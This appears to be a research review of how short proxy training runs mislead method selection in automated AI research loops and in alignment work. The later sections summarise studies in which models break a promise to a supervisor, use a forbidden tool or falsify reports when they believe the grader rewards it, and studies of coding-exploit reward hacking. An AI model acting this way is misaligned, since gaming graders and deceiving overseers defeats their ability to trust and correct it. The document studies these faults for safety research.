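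Xu and colleagues also found a benefit that grows with model size. They added training on text with some tokens masked to autoregressive models that also used strong weight decay. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 in one with 1.4 billion. A test on the small model alone would have correctly favoured the method but shown only a fifth of the larger model's gain, and a team might easily have decided that so small a gain was not worth the additional compute. Not all benefits grow this way; in one benchmark, optimiser speedups shrank with model size.

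A poor choice of measurement can also exaggerate a method's early disadvantage. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to repeat the single-pass comparison. The usual score tests a diffusion model on filling in tokens in random order, although in use it starts with the tokens it is most confident about. By that score, diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much compute as autoregressive ones. Scoring the same models in the order they use in practice reduced this to 12.8 times. Newer diffusion designs that generate text in short blocks needed 3.0 to 7.8 times as much.

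### Settings that reversed between two image models

An AI agent ran into several reversals of this kind while designing image classifiers. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), the agent ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, changing one thing at a time and keeping the change only if accuracy improved. It first worked on a model with 5.8 million parameters and a dataset with ten classes of image. When it moved to 22 million parameters and a dataset with a hundred classes, three of its earlier findings no longer held.

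| Technique | Effect on accuracy at 5.8 million parameters | Effect on accuracy at 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (making the correct labels slightly less certain) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the network) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

All three methods are forms of regularisation, and they made the small model worse and the large one better. This makes sense because a larger model can memorise more of its training data, so it can benefit more from regularisation.

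However, the dataset changed along with the model, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that differences in the training and evaluation protocol may explain part of the effect. Mixup could have helped on a hundred-class problem even at 5.8 million parameters. The agent also ran only a single sequence of experiments, so the 0.13-point effect could easily be noise. The case is better evidence that findings can fail to carry over to a new project than that a change in model size alone can reverse them.

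The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and needed several experiments to correct them. It reconsidered them only after the researchers told it to retune. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held, such as model size, dataset and length of training, and automatically retesting the most important findings when those conditions change. Their proposal covers changes that the agent accepted, but methods it rejected at the small size would need retesting too.

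*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict how the best settings will change in runs that use more compute. The agent works from the best settings found in experiments that use less compute, along with details such as model size and amount of data. The paper reports better results than existing automatic tuners in experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Like other predictors trained on past runs, the agent would have little relevant data for a newly invented method.

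### How far to trust a small proxy

For candidates as similar as the datasets in DataDecide, predictions are correct 80 per cent of the time on average, but accuracy varies widely between pairs. Suppose the gaps between pairs of datasets in the small models have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure), and the scores at the two sizes again follow a joint normal distribution.

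| Lead in the small models | Chance that the leader also wins in the large models |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 55% |
| 1 point | 75% |
| 2 points | 92% |
| 4 points | 99.7% |

When one dataset leads by 0.2 points, picking the leader is hardly better than picking at random. The wrong choice will usually do little harm, but a team that cares about the difference should test both datasets at a larger size. When the lead is 4 points, the team can almost always drop the weaker dataset safely.

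That confidence doesn't extend to every large gap. Diffusion's enormous deficit of 3.6 after a single pass vanished in the large runs because they, unlike the small ones, reused their data hundreds of times. A team can trust a large lead in a proxy run when the proxy resembles the full run in the conditions that affect the two methods differently. For datasets that differ in filtering, a smaller model trained for the same number of passes may be close enough. For a method meant to prevent memorisation, the proxy has to train long enough for the rival method to start memorising. With alignment methods, whose safety effects may depend on model size, a team may not know in advance which conditions matter, so it should be slower to rely on a large gap in a small model.

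## What automated research loops select with short training budgets

In an automated research loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change, trains a model briefly, and keeps or reverts the change according to the resulting score. A researcher who relies on a proxy run can stop and ask whether it resembles the full run, but the loop relies on proxy runs hundreds of times, usually without anyone checking each decision.

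The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. The agent can edit a single file, which contains the training code for a small language model. After each edit it trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on validation text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. (Some agents that do alignment research work in a similar way.)

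Autoresearch is a harsher test for slow starters than the first rung of successive halving, where they only have to finish in the top third. An edit in autoresearch gets one comparison and has to beat the best version so far.

### Results in the loop's favour

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by about 11 per cent. Edits chosen on five-minute runs of one model were therefore useful as a group on a larger one. Karpathy applied them all together, so the figure doesn't show whether each one helped. The larger model was also still fairly small.

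In the plan Kahn quotes, Karpathy suggests that agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, rather than relying on the smallest runs alone. This amounts to successive halving with model size in place of training time.

Human contests that reward fast training have produced at least one method that lasted. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 records from the contest. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, which developers later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

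The best evidence that a few minutes of training are often enough comes from Meta. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent pairs of candidate solutions to machine-learning tasks and let it run small pilot experiments before choosing one. The agent picked the better candidate 78.5 per cent of the time with five minutes for the pilots and 82.8 per cent with 30 minutes. With four hours, 48 times the shortest budget, it reached 84.0 per cent, a gain of only 5.5 percentage points.

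Only some of that accuracy came from the pilots, since models were already right about two thirds of the time when they read just the code and the results of earlier experiments. Foster and colleagues had also removed pairs whose final scores were nearly equal. Still, if it often took hours of training to tell which candidate was better, four-hour pilots should have helped much more than they did.

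The agent also became much less accurate when its short pilot runs left out the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation (random alterations to the training examples), because many candidates depended on them.

### Five minutes against two hours

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) adapted autoresearch to models of drug-like molecules and proteins. To check how well its five-minute runs predict longer ones, Wijaya drew 20 architectures at random, varying features such as depth and width, and trained each for five minutes and for two hours on molecules written as strings of characters. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. Wijaya concludes that five-minute runs can identify large improvements but can't reliably rank architectures of similar quality.

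To estimate roughly what this means for pruning, suppose a team tests 81 architectures like these for five minutes and the scores at the two training lengths follow a joint normal distribution. A rank correlation of 0.54 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.56.

The best of 81 candidates after two hours is on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. Its five-minute score should then be about 0.56 × 2.4, or 1.4, standard deviations better than the mean, give or take 0.9. That score must be 0.43 standard deviations better than the mean to reach the top third and 1.22 to reach the top ninth. The best candidate therefore survives a cut to the top third about 86 per cent of the time and to the top ninth about 56 per cent of the time. Random selection would keep it 33 and 11 per cent of the time.

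These estimates are very uncertain, because a sample of 20 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.8. The best candidate would survive the two cuts 43 and 17 per cent of the time at the low end of that range, and 99 and 87 per cent of the time at the high end. The calculation also assumes that the candidates vary as much as Wijaya's random architectures did.

A team that keeps only the five-minute winner would get, on average, 56 per cent of the best candidate's improvement over a typical one. Akhbari (2026) notes in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that the more candidates a system ranks on an imperfect score, the likelier it is that the top one is overrated. In the normal model, the five-minute winner among 81 candidates looks 2.4 standard deviations better than average but is really 1.4 better. The winner among 700 looks 3.1 better but is about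 1.8 better. The wider search still finds a better architecture, but exaggerates the improvement more.

Autoresearch compares a program with a slightly edited version of itself, so the performance gaps are usually much smaller than those between random architectures. Under the same model, a candidate that leads by two standard deviations after five minutes is still ahead after two hours 83 per cent of the time. With a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure falls to 52 per cent. The true figure for small edits is probably higher, because two nearly identical programs should speed up or slow down together.

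Some of the disagreement between the five-minute and two-hour rankings may come from repeated data rather than slow starts. The default model went through the molecule dataset about three times in five minutes. At the same speed, it would go through it about 70 times in two hours, so architectures that resist memorisation could move up the ranking, as diffusion models did when text was scarce. Wijaya reports no similar test on English text, where architectural changes made more difference and the early ranking might be more reliable.

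### Penalties that shrink with more training

A correlation doesn't show which kinds of method a short run underrates. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) investigated this in 613 runs of training code derived from autoresearch. The main experiment tested five settings, each at a low or high value, in 16 combinations chosen to separate the average effect of each setting from those of the others.

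The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the loss, measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of new text. A positive number means the change made the model worse.

| Change | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the batch from 262,144 to 524,288 tokens | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Raising the depth from 6 to 8 layers | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
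| Raising the ratio of width to depth from 48 to 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Raising the main learning rate from 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |

The two-minute figures come from a single random seed, and the others average over five. All four effects shrink quickly. A run with a fixed time limit makes fewer updates if the batches or the model are larger, because each update takes longer. In the first few minutes, the number of updates probably matters more than anything else. A loop with a two-minute budget would therefore tend to pick small batches, small models and high learning rates.

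On average, no penalty became an advantage within ten minutes, but the depth penalty disappeared for models of intermediate width. The eight-layer version trailed the six-layer one by 0.117 after two minutes and 0.019 after five, and matched it after ten.

Chavarro Polania then trained four recipes for an hour, with four seeds each. The first had the best average in the ten-minute experiment. The second came from a greedy search that accepted a change only if it lowered the ten-minute loss, as autoresearch does with five-minute runs. The third was the eight-layer model of intermediate width, and the fourth was a deliberately weaker control.

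| Recipe | Loss after 10 minutes | Loss after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten-minute experiment | 1.089 | 0.984 |
| Winner of the greedy search | 1.090 | 0.982 |
| Eight layers, intermediate width | 1.096 | 0.975 |
| Control | 1.140 | 1.002 |

The recipe in third place after ten minutes was clearly the best after an hour. It was also the largest of the top three, with 50.3 million parameters against 39.8 million. Chavarro Polania therefore cannot credit the win to the method of screening settings and then refining the best region, because a larger model may do better once it has had time to train. Whatever the cause, discarding the eventual winner early is the kind of mistake a short-budget loop would make. But experienced researchers already know that larger models need longer runs, so the reversal provides little evidence about how a new training method would behave.

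The ranking also depended on the hardware. The results above came from an A100 processor. On a different processor, the L40S, the eight-layer recipe already led after 10 minutes, and the recipe that had won the 10-minute experiment came last of the four after both 10 and 60 minutes. How far a recipe gets within a time limit depends on the machine, so a loop may reject an edit on one processor that it would have kept on another.

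### Six winning programs retrained for an hour

These studies compared fixed sets of recipes. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead tested programs that research agents had written and selected themselves. The agents start from a version of Karpathy's training program, called the reference, and try to make it more efficient in one of nine ways. Each candidate trains for ten minutes, and each search gets 100 experiments.

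Chen, Ge and colleagues took six winning programs from the searches that aimed to reach a fixed loss in less time, with fewer tokens or with fewer updates. They retrained the unchanged programs from scratch for 60 minutes, alongside the reference.

| Aim of the search | Search method | Led the reference until about | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | Sequential Search | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
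| Less time | AutoScientists | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Fewer tokens | GEAR | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Fewer tokens | Sequential Search | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | not listed | 0.9409 |
| Fewer updates | Sequential Search | not listed | 0.9365 |
| (Reference) | none | | 0.9295 |

Four of the programs stayed ahead of the reference for more than four times the length of the runs the agents had used to choose them. In 30 minutes, the GEAR program reached a loss that the reference took almost 48 minutes to reach, and it used 43 per cent fewer tokens than the reference's 1.8 billion. These would have been good choices for a team planning half-hour runs, but by 60 minutes all six programs were behind the reference.

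Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute the fading to the programs' learning-rate schedules, which the agents had adapted to short runs. The GEAR program's learning rate fell to its floor of 2 per cent after about 27 minutes. In the AutoScientists program for saving time, it reached zero after about 24 minutes and the model stopped learning. Its loss was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. The comparison was therefore between a model that learned for about 24 minutes and one that learned for an hour.

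The agents in the experiment picked programs whose lead faded in longer runs, but much of the fading came from schedules that an engineer would normally have stretched to match. With that change, the programs might have kept their lead. They are also an extreme case, because the searches explicitly rewarded reaching a target loss quickly, whereas autoresearch rewards the lowest loss at the end of a fixed time.

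The ideas in the programs may carry over to longer training better than the programs themselves do. In another experiment, Chen, Ge and colleagues collected ideas from all the searches into a library and gave it to an agent that could train each candidate for up to an hour. The best design reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of the same size. It drew on ten ideas from the ten-minute searches, including lower weight decay, a different way of lowering the learning rate, and a shorter attention window.

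None of the 56 candidates in the first round of this search beat the reference, but 44 of 56 did in the second round, and 203 of 305 did over all six rounds. Anyone who had stopped after the first round would have concluded that the ideas didn't work in longer runs, but the agent had to adapt and combine them first. There was no matching search that started without a library, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the old ideas and how much from running 305 new experiments.

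Short runs can also be worthwhile despite their errors because they let a search try more candidates. Chen, Ge and colleagues ran four searches for the smallest model that met a loose quality limit, each with 20 hours of processor time. The search that trained 60 candidates for 20 minutes each found a model with about 123,000 parameters. The smallest model found by training 12 candidates for 100 minutes each had 7.9 million, although its loss was much better. They ran only one search per setting, so this is weak evidence about the best run length.

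### What happens to the edits that loops reject

The retrained programs are evidence that loops pick methods whose advantage fades with longer training. The concern about slow starters depends on a separate claim, that loops reject methods that would have won if trained for longer. Most of the evidence for that claim is indirect, because researchers rarely rerun rejected edits for longer.

Two indirect arguments suggest that short training budgets can eliminate good candidates. Under the normal model, if the correlation is really about 0.56, keeping only the top ninth loses the best candidate 44 per cent of the time. The penalties for larger models also shrink with longer training, so a loop that trained for two minutes would reject the larger models that do well after an hour. In Chavarro Polania's study, the greedy search settled on a six-layer model although an eight-layer one was better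 at 60 minutes. This is nearly a direct demonstration, but it concerns model size, and the loss differed by only 0.007.

Published successes don't show which ideas were tried and rejected. METR warns that the speedrun's history suffers from survivorship bias because it records only the ideas that worked. Kahn's account of autoresearch likewise describes the 20 changes Karpathy kept but not the roughly 680 other experiments.

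Alternatives may get little testing, as a larger project shows. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model with 4 billion parameters into a general assistant. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data. None ran a controlled comparison with another source.

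After 36 hours, one agent noticed this and trained a new version from the raw model on other data. It scored about 55 on the development tests, while the team's best model scored about 62. Merging the two made the best model worse at logic puzzles, so the agent dropped the new version. A second alternative was also dropped. Each alternative got one round of experiments, whereas four agents had already worked on the main line for a day and a half. The agent's first model on the main line had scored 49.7 and its next major version 57.3, so 55 was not obviously bad for a first attempt.

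The alternative might still have lost. The agent could have used everything the team had learned by then, so the comparison with the main line's early scores is too generous to the alternative. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the clearest limit on the agents was how few different ideas they tried.

Rejecting candidates can also bias the data that researchers use to evaluate loops. When Foster and colleagues tested their agent's choices, they counted a candidate as better if it or its descendants eventually reached the higher score. They acknowledge that this measure favours candidates with strong early scores, because the original search had spent more effort improving them.

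The library experiment in Auto-Research Arena may have reused some edits that the original searches had rejected. Those searches had accepted only 20 of the 32 findings in the benchmark's catalogue. The winning design drew on ten ideas, but the record shows only which search each idea came from, not whether that search had accepted it.

A researcher could directly test what share of rejected edits would overtake the version they failed to beat if both were trained for two hours. Wijaya published the logs and code changes from 3,106 experiments, with about 100 in each search. The researcher could pick 100 reverted edits at random, train each for two hours, and compare it with a two-hour run of the version it failed to beat. At $0.44 an hour, the price Wijaya paid for a processor, training the edited versions would cost $88 and the comparison runs would cost at most another $88.

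### Changes that work only in pairs

A loop with longer runs would still reject some good edits, because some changes help only in combination with another. In an invented example, a program has a loss of 1.000. One change alone raises it to 1.004, another alone raises it to 1.002, and the two together lower it to 0.985. A loop that tests one change at a time reverts each one and never tests them together. This is similar to a slow start, except that the benefit depends on a second edit rather than on more training time.

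Wen and colleagues found that Lion needs a much higher weight decay than AdamW. An agent that replaces AdamW with Lion without changing the weight decay may revert the swap, then find that raising the weight decay under AdamW doesn't help either.

Testing all 244,650 pairs of the 700 edits in Karpathy's run, at five minutes each, would take a single processor more than two years. An agent therefore has to guess which changes to test together. Language-model agents have an advantage over random search because they may know from the research literature that one change requires another. Wijaya's instructions were to make "one coherent modification" at a time, which allows two edits that serve the same purpose.

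How often this problem matters is unclear. In a follow-up experiment, Chavarro Polania measured how settings affect each other when the batch size is fixed. After five minutes, raising the depth from six to eight layers increased the loss at both learning rates, by 0.028 at the low one and 0.017 at the high one. The interactions were real but generally smaller than the effects of the individual settings, so testing one change at a time would have misled the search only slightly. However, the settings were all familiar, and a new method may depend more heavily on other changes made alongside it.

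A search that keeps more than one program can leave room for pairs of changes that help only in combination. In Auto-Research Arena, Sequential Search builds on a single program, while Beam Search keeps up to four, so a change that makes a program slightly worse can be kept long enough for a second change to improve the result. Beam Search still did worse overall than Sequential Search with both of the language models that Chen, Ge and colleagues tested. With a limit of 100 experiments, following several lines at once meant less progress on each.

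An agent can also investigate why a change failed before reverting it. In Athanor, one agent found that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as most tests required. Reinforcement learning did not fix this at first. After 25 steps, most scores on a small validation set had barely changed, and the mathematics score had fallen from 0.36 to 0.23. Under a strict keep-or-revert rule, the agent would have gone back to the earlier model.

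The agent instead read the answers the model had produced during training. These were randomly sampled, which rarely led to repetition, so training almost never penalised it. The agent made the model choose the most probable token throughout a quarter of its practice answers, rebuilt the set of problems and started again. On the validation set, the number of answers stuck in repetition fell from 86 to 18 within 20 steps. After 40 steps, the full development score had risen from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

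## Whether safety benefits arrive late

The argument's fourth premise is that alignment methods tend to show their benefits later than competing methods do. "Later" can mean that a benefit appears only after more steps of the same training, after a later training stage, in a larger model, or on a longer or harder test.

Each kind of delay needs a different response. Doubling the length of a trial may be enough if the benefit needs more training steps. It won't help if the benefit appears only after a customer fine-tunes the model for another purpose, in a model ten times the size, or when an attacker searches for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals.

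### Faults that grow during training

Most of the recent evidence about more training steps concerns faults rather than remedies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

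Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, with no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented articles and memos describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

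| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run, while its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the study's four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two.

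Other models may not develop the fault at all. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to another, while the GPT-OSS models do. A team testing a remedy for reward-seeking may therefore choose a model that won't develop the problem even with longer training.

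### How a late fault hides a good remedy

None of these experiments tested a remedy, so the claim that benefits arrive late is an inference from the finding that faults do. The reasoning is that while a fault is still rare, a method that prevents it has almost nothing to prevent and scores about the same as doing nothing.

A model from population genetics makes the inference more precise. In the standard replicator equation, a behaviour that earns more reward than its alternatives spreads at a steady rate, if we measure its frequency p in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). After n batches of training the log-odds are

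L(n) = L(0) + κηg·n

where g is the behaviour's reward advantage, in standard deviations, over the model's other answers, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of its answers before reinforcement learning and that κηg is 0.01. One remedy improves the grader, which halves the advantage of misbehaving. Another is a round of fine-tuning beforehand that cuts the starting rate to a tenth but leaves the advantage alone. (All these numbers are invented.)

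| Batches | Misbehaviour with no remedy | With the better grader | With fine-tuning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 12.9% | 68.8% |

A team that compares the remedies after 100 batches will prefer fine-tuning, if it can detect a difference. In a test of 1,000 answers, it should expect about three cases of misbehaviour with no remedy, two with the better grader and none with fine-tuning. The better grader becomes the more effective remedy after about 460 batches, and is much more effective by 1,000. Fine-tuning beforehand only delays the spread of misbehaviour, by about 230 batches.

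A late fault can therefore make a good alignment method start slowly, but a team can use the same equation to notice this early. After 100 batches, the frequency of misbehaviour is still a poor guide to which grader is better, whereas the reward advantage of misbehaviour is half as large with the better grader from the first batch. A team that measures how much extra reward misbehaviour earns, as well as how often it happens, could choose correctly before training starts.

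There is some evidence that measurements taken before training can predict its later effects. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions made from a model's state just before reinforcement learning, using a replicator equation with its constant fitted to a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Measurements taken before the first step also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, even though its frequency could change dramatically during training.

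The prediction needs some examples of the misbehaviour to score. If the model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of its answers, 10,000 answers contain about ten examples. A behaviour that the model never shows at the start would need another approach, such as writing examples by hand. The prediction will also fail if the advantage changes during the run.

Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves. In a small simulation where reward depended on the quality of an action, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied how strongly an additional trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. To predict which faults will grow, a team therefore has to check what tends to accompany high reward, as well as what the grader is designed to reward.

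Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough.

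If training covers 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns extra reward in one per cent of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn it throughout. A proxy run usually covers only a few kinds of task, so it may never produce the general habit, however many steps it runs.

These arguments apply to methods that have to act before or during the run. If a team has a late checkpoint with the fault, it can test repairs on that checkpoint in short runs, because the fault is present from the start of each run. Judging the repair may still be difficult. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader wants in that setting. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they recommend checking for reward-seeking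 during training and not only after deployment.

### When to add safety data to pretraining

Some benefits depend on what happens to a model after the method has been applied. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They prepared safety data in three forms: harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, the worst pages turned into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and harmful passages with a special tag inserted at random points. One model received this data from the start, another after 20 per cent of its training and a third after 60 per cent. The second and third models trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth did so throughout.

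Sam and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests straight after pretraining, then after instruction tuning (which included some safety training), and then after one pass over a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier research had shown that harmless fine-tuning of this kind, though unrelated to safety, can weaken a model's refusals. The team also attacked the models with suffixes, strings of text that a program had optimised to make each model comply.

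Some answers came from ordinary sampling and others from SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate answers at once and discards those in which the model assigns the highest probability to the tag for harmful text coming next.

| Test | Safest starting points with ordinary sampling | Safest starting points with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
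| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attack with optimised suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, starting at 60 per cent was among the best choices for a newly pretrained model but was no longer the best after the mathematics training. The effects of timing were also clearest after that training. A team could therefore finish pretraining every model, compare them carefully, and still get a weak or misleading result.

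The missing step in this case, one pass over a small set of mathematics problems, requires very little training compared with 600 billion tokens, so a team can add it to every trial. Knowing which later stages to imitate is harder, especially for a company that releases its models for others to fine-tune.

The study can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts on safety data later also sees less of it. Safety data is present for 480 billion tokens of training when it is introduced 20 per cent of the way through, and for 240 billion when it is introduced at 60 per cent. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. Quantity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still account for some of the differences between starting points.

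Sam and colleagues suggest that the delayed start may help because the model first learns language and general knowledge, which the safety lessons can then build on, but they did not test this. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and an early start gives the model longer to learn that link.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

A related method tries to influence how a model expects AI systems to behave. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web text, one got text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two got ordinary text plus about one per cent synthetic documents. For one of these last two models, the synthetic documents showed AI systems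 behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other they showed AI systems behaving badly.

For the test, each model had to choose between a good and a bad action in several thousand scenarios. The table shows how often the newly pretrained models chose the bad one. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
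|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The benefit was large both before and after this additional training, so a team that judged the method right after pretraining would have made the right decision.

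The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored worst of the four before the later training, but ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Someone judging by the early score alone would not choose these documents as a safety measure.

The experiment also tested whether the good documents have to be present from the start. In one variant, the model received them only in a final stretch of a billion tokens, half of which came from the synthetic documents. Just after this training, late insertion looked better than spreading the documents throughout pretraining. After the later stages it did slightly worse, with bad choices in 15.2 per cent of cases compared with 13.2 per cent. Spreading the documents throughout required about ten times as many of them. Each full pretraining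 run took around 20,000 hours on H100 processors, so there were no repeats with different seeds, and a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

These results are mostly evidence against a long delay. A team could train an existing model on the documents in a short run and see most of the benefit, though the short run would, if anything, exaggerate it.

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning for reasoning, which most leading developers now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that included it. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI and another copy on a similar amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on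 mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

On the scenario questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic tests, most of the difference between the effects of good and bad documents disappeared. The benefit appeared early and then faded, the opposite of a slow start. OpenAI acknowledges that it might have lasted with more documents or with documents added earlier. A safety-training stage could also have strengthened or weakened it.

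One possible explanation, based on the replicator equation, is that a method that only makes a behaviour rarer at the start delays its growth without removing the reward that drives it. But a head start can also matter more than that equation implies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which reinforcement learning builds on whatever the model already tends to do. Whether a good early score lasts will depend on which account is closer to the truth for the behaviour in question.

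### Benefits that need a larger model

The best-known examples of safety benefits that depend on model size come from the AI company Anthropic between 2021 and 2023. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that simple interventions such as prompting helped more as model size increased, and did not harm the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that small models got much worse at many standard tests after alignment training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did not get worse, and they improved when tested without worked examples.

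In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) asked models to avoid stereotypes and discrimination in their answers. Models became able to follow such requests at about 22 billion parameters, and they usually improved with size and further training from human feedback.

In the last two cases, a trial on a small model would have misled researchers in a different way. With the training that Bai and colleagues studied, a small model would have shown a large drop in performance that larger models don't have, and with moral self-correction it would have shown no benefit. A longer run of the small model seems unlikely to have corrected either impression.

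Developers now get much more out of small models than they did in 2022, so 22 billion parameters is no longer a useful threshold for planning. But a method probably still can't work until the model has the abilities it relies on. Moral self-correction, for example, requires a model to understand what discrimination is and to apply an instruction about it.

The same reasoning applies to methods for supervising models stronger than their supervisors. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. If the debaters can't find the flaws in each other's arguments, the debate won't help the judge. A poor result from small debaters may therefore be due more to their limited abilities than to the method. Even if small debaters did well, the judge might not be able to follow much stronger ones.

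Recent evidence on model size is mixed and more limited. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) suggesting that larger models more strongly retain the tendencies they learned in pretraining. That would make safety data in pretraining more valuable for larger models, but Tice and colleagues say it is not yet known how such interventions scale.

Benefits can also shrink as models improve. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The method worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and much less well on other models. They think this is mainly because their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models and because newer models have less room to improve. If a method's benefit shrinks in this way, a trial on an older or weaker model would overstate the benefit for newer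 ones.

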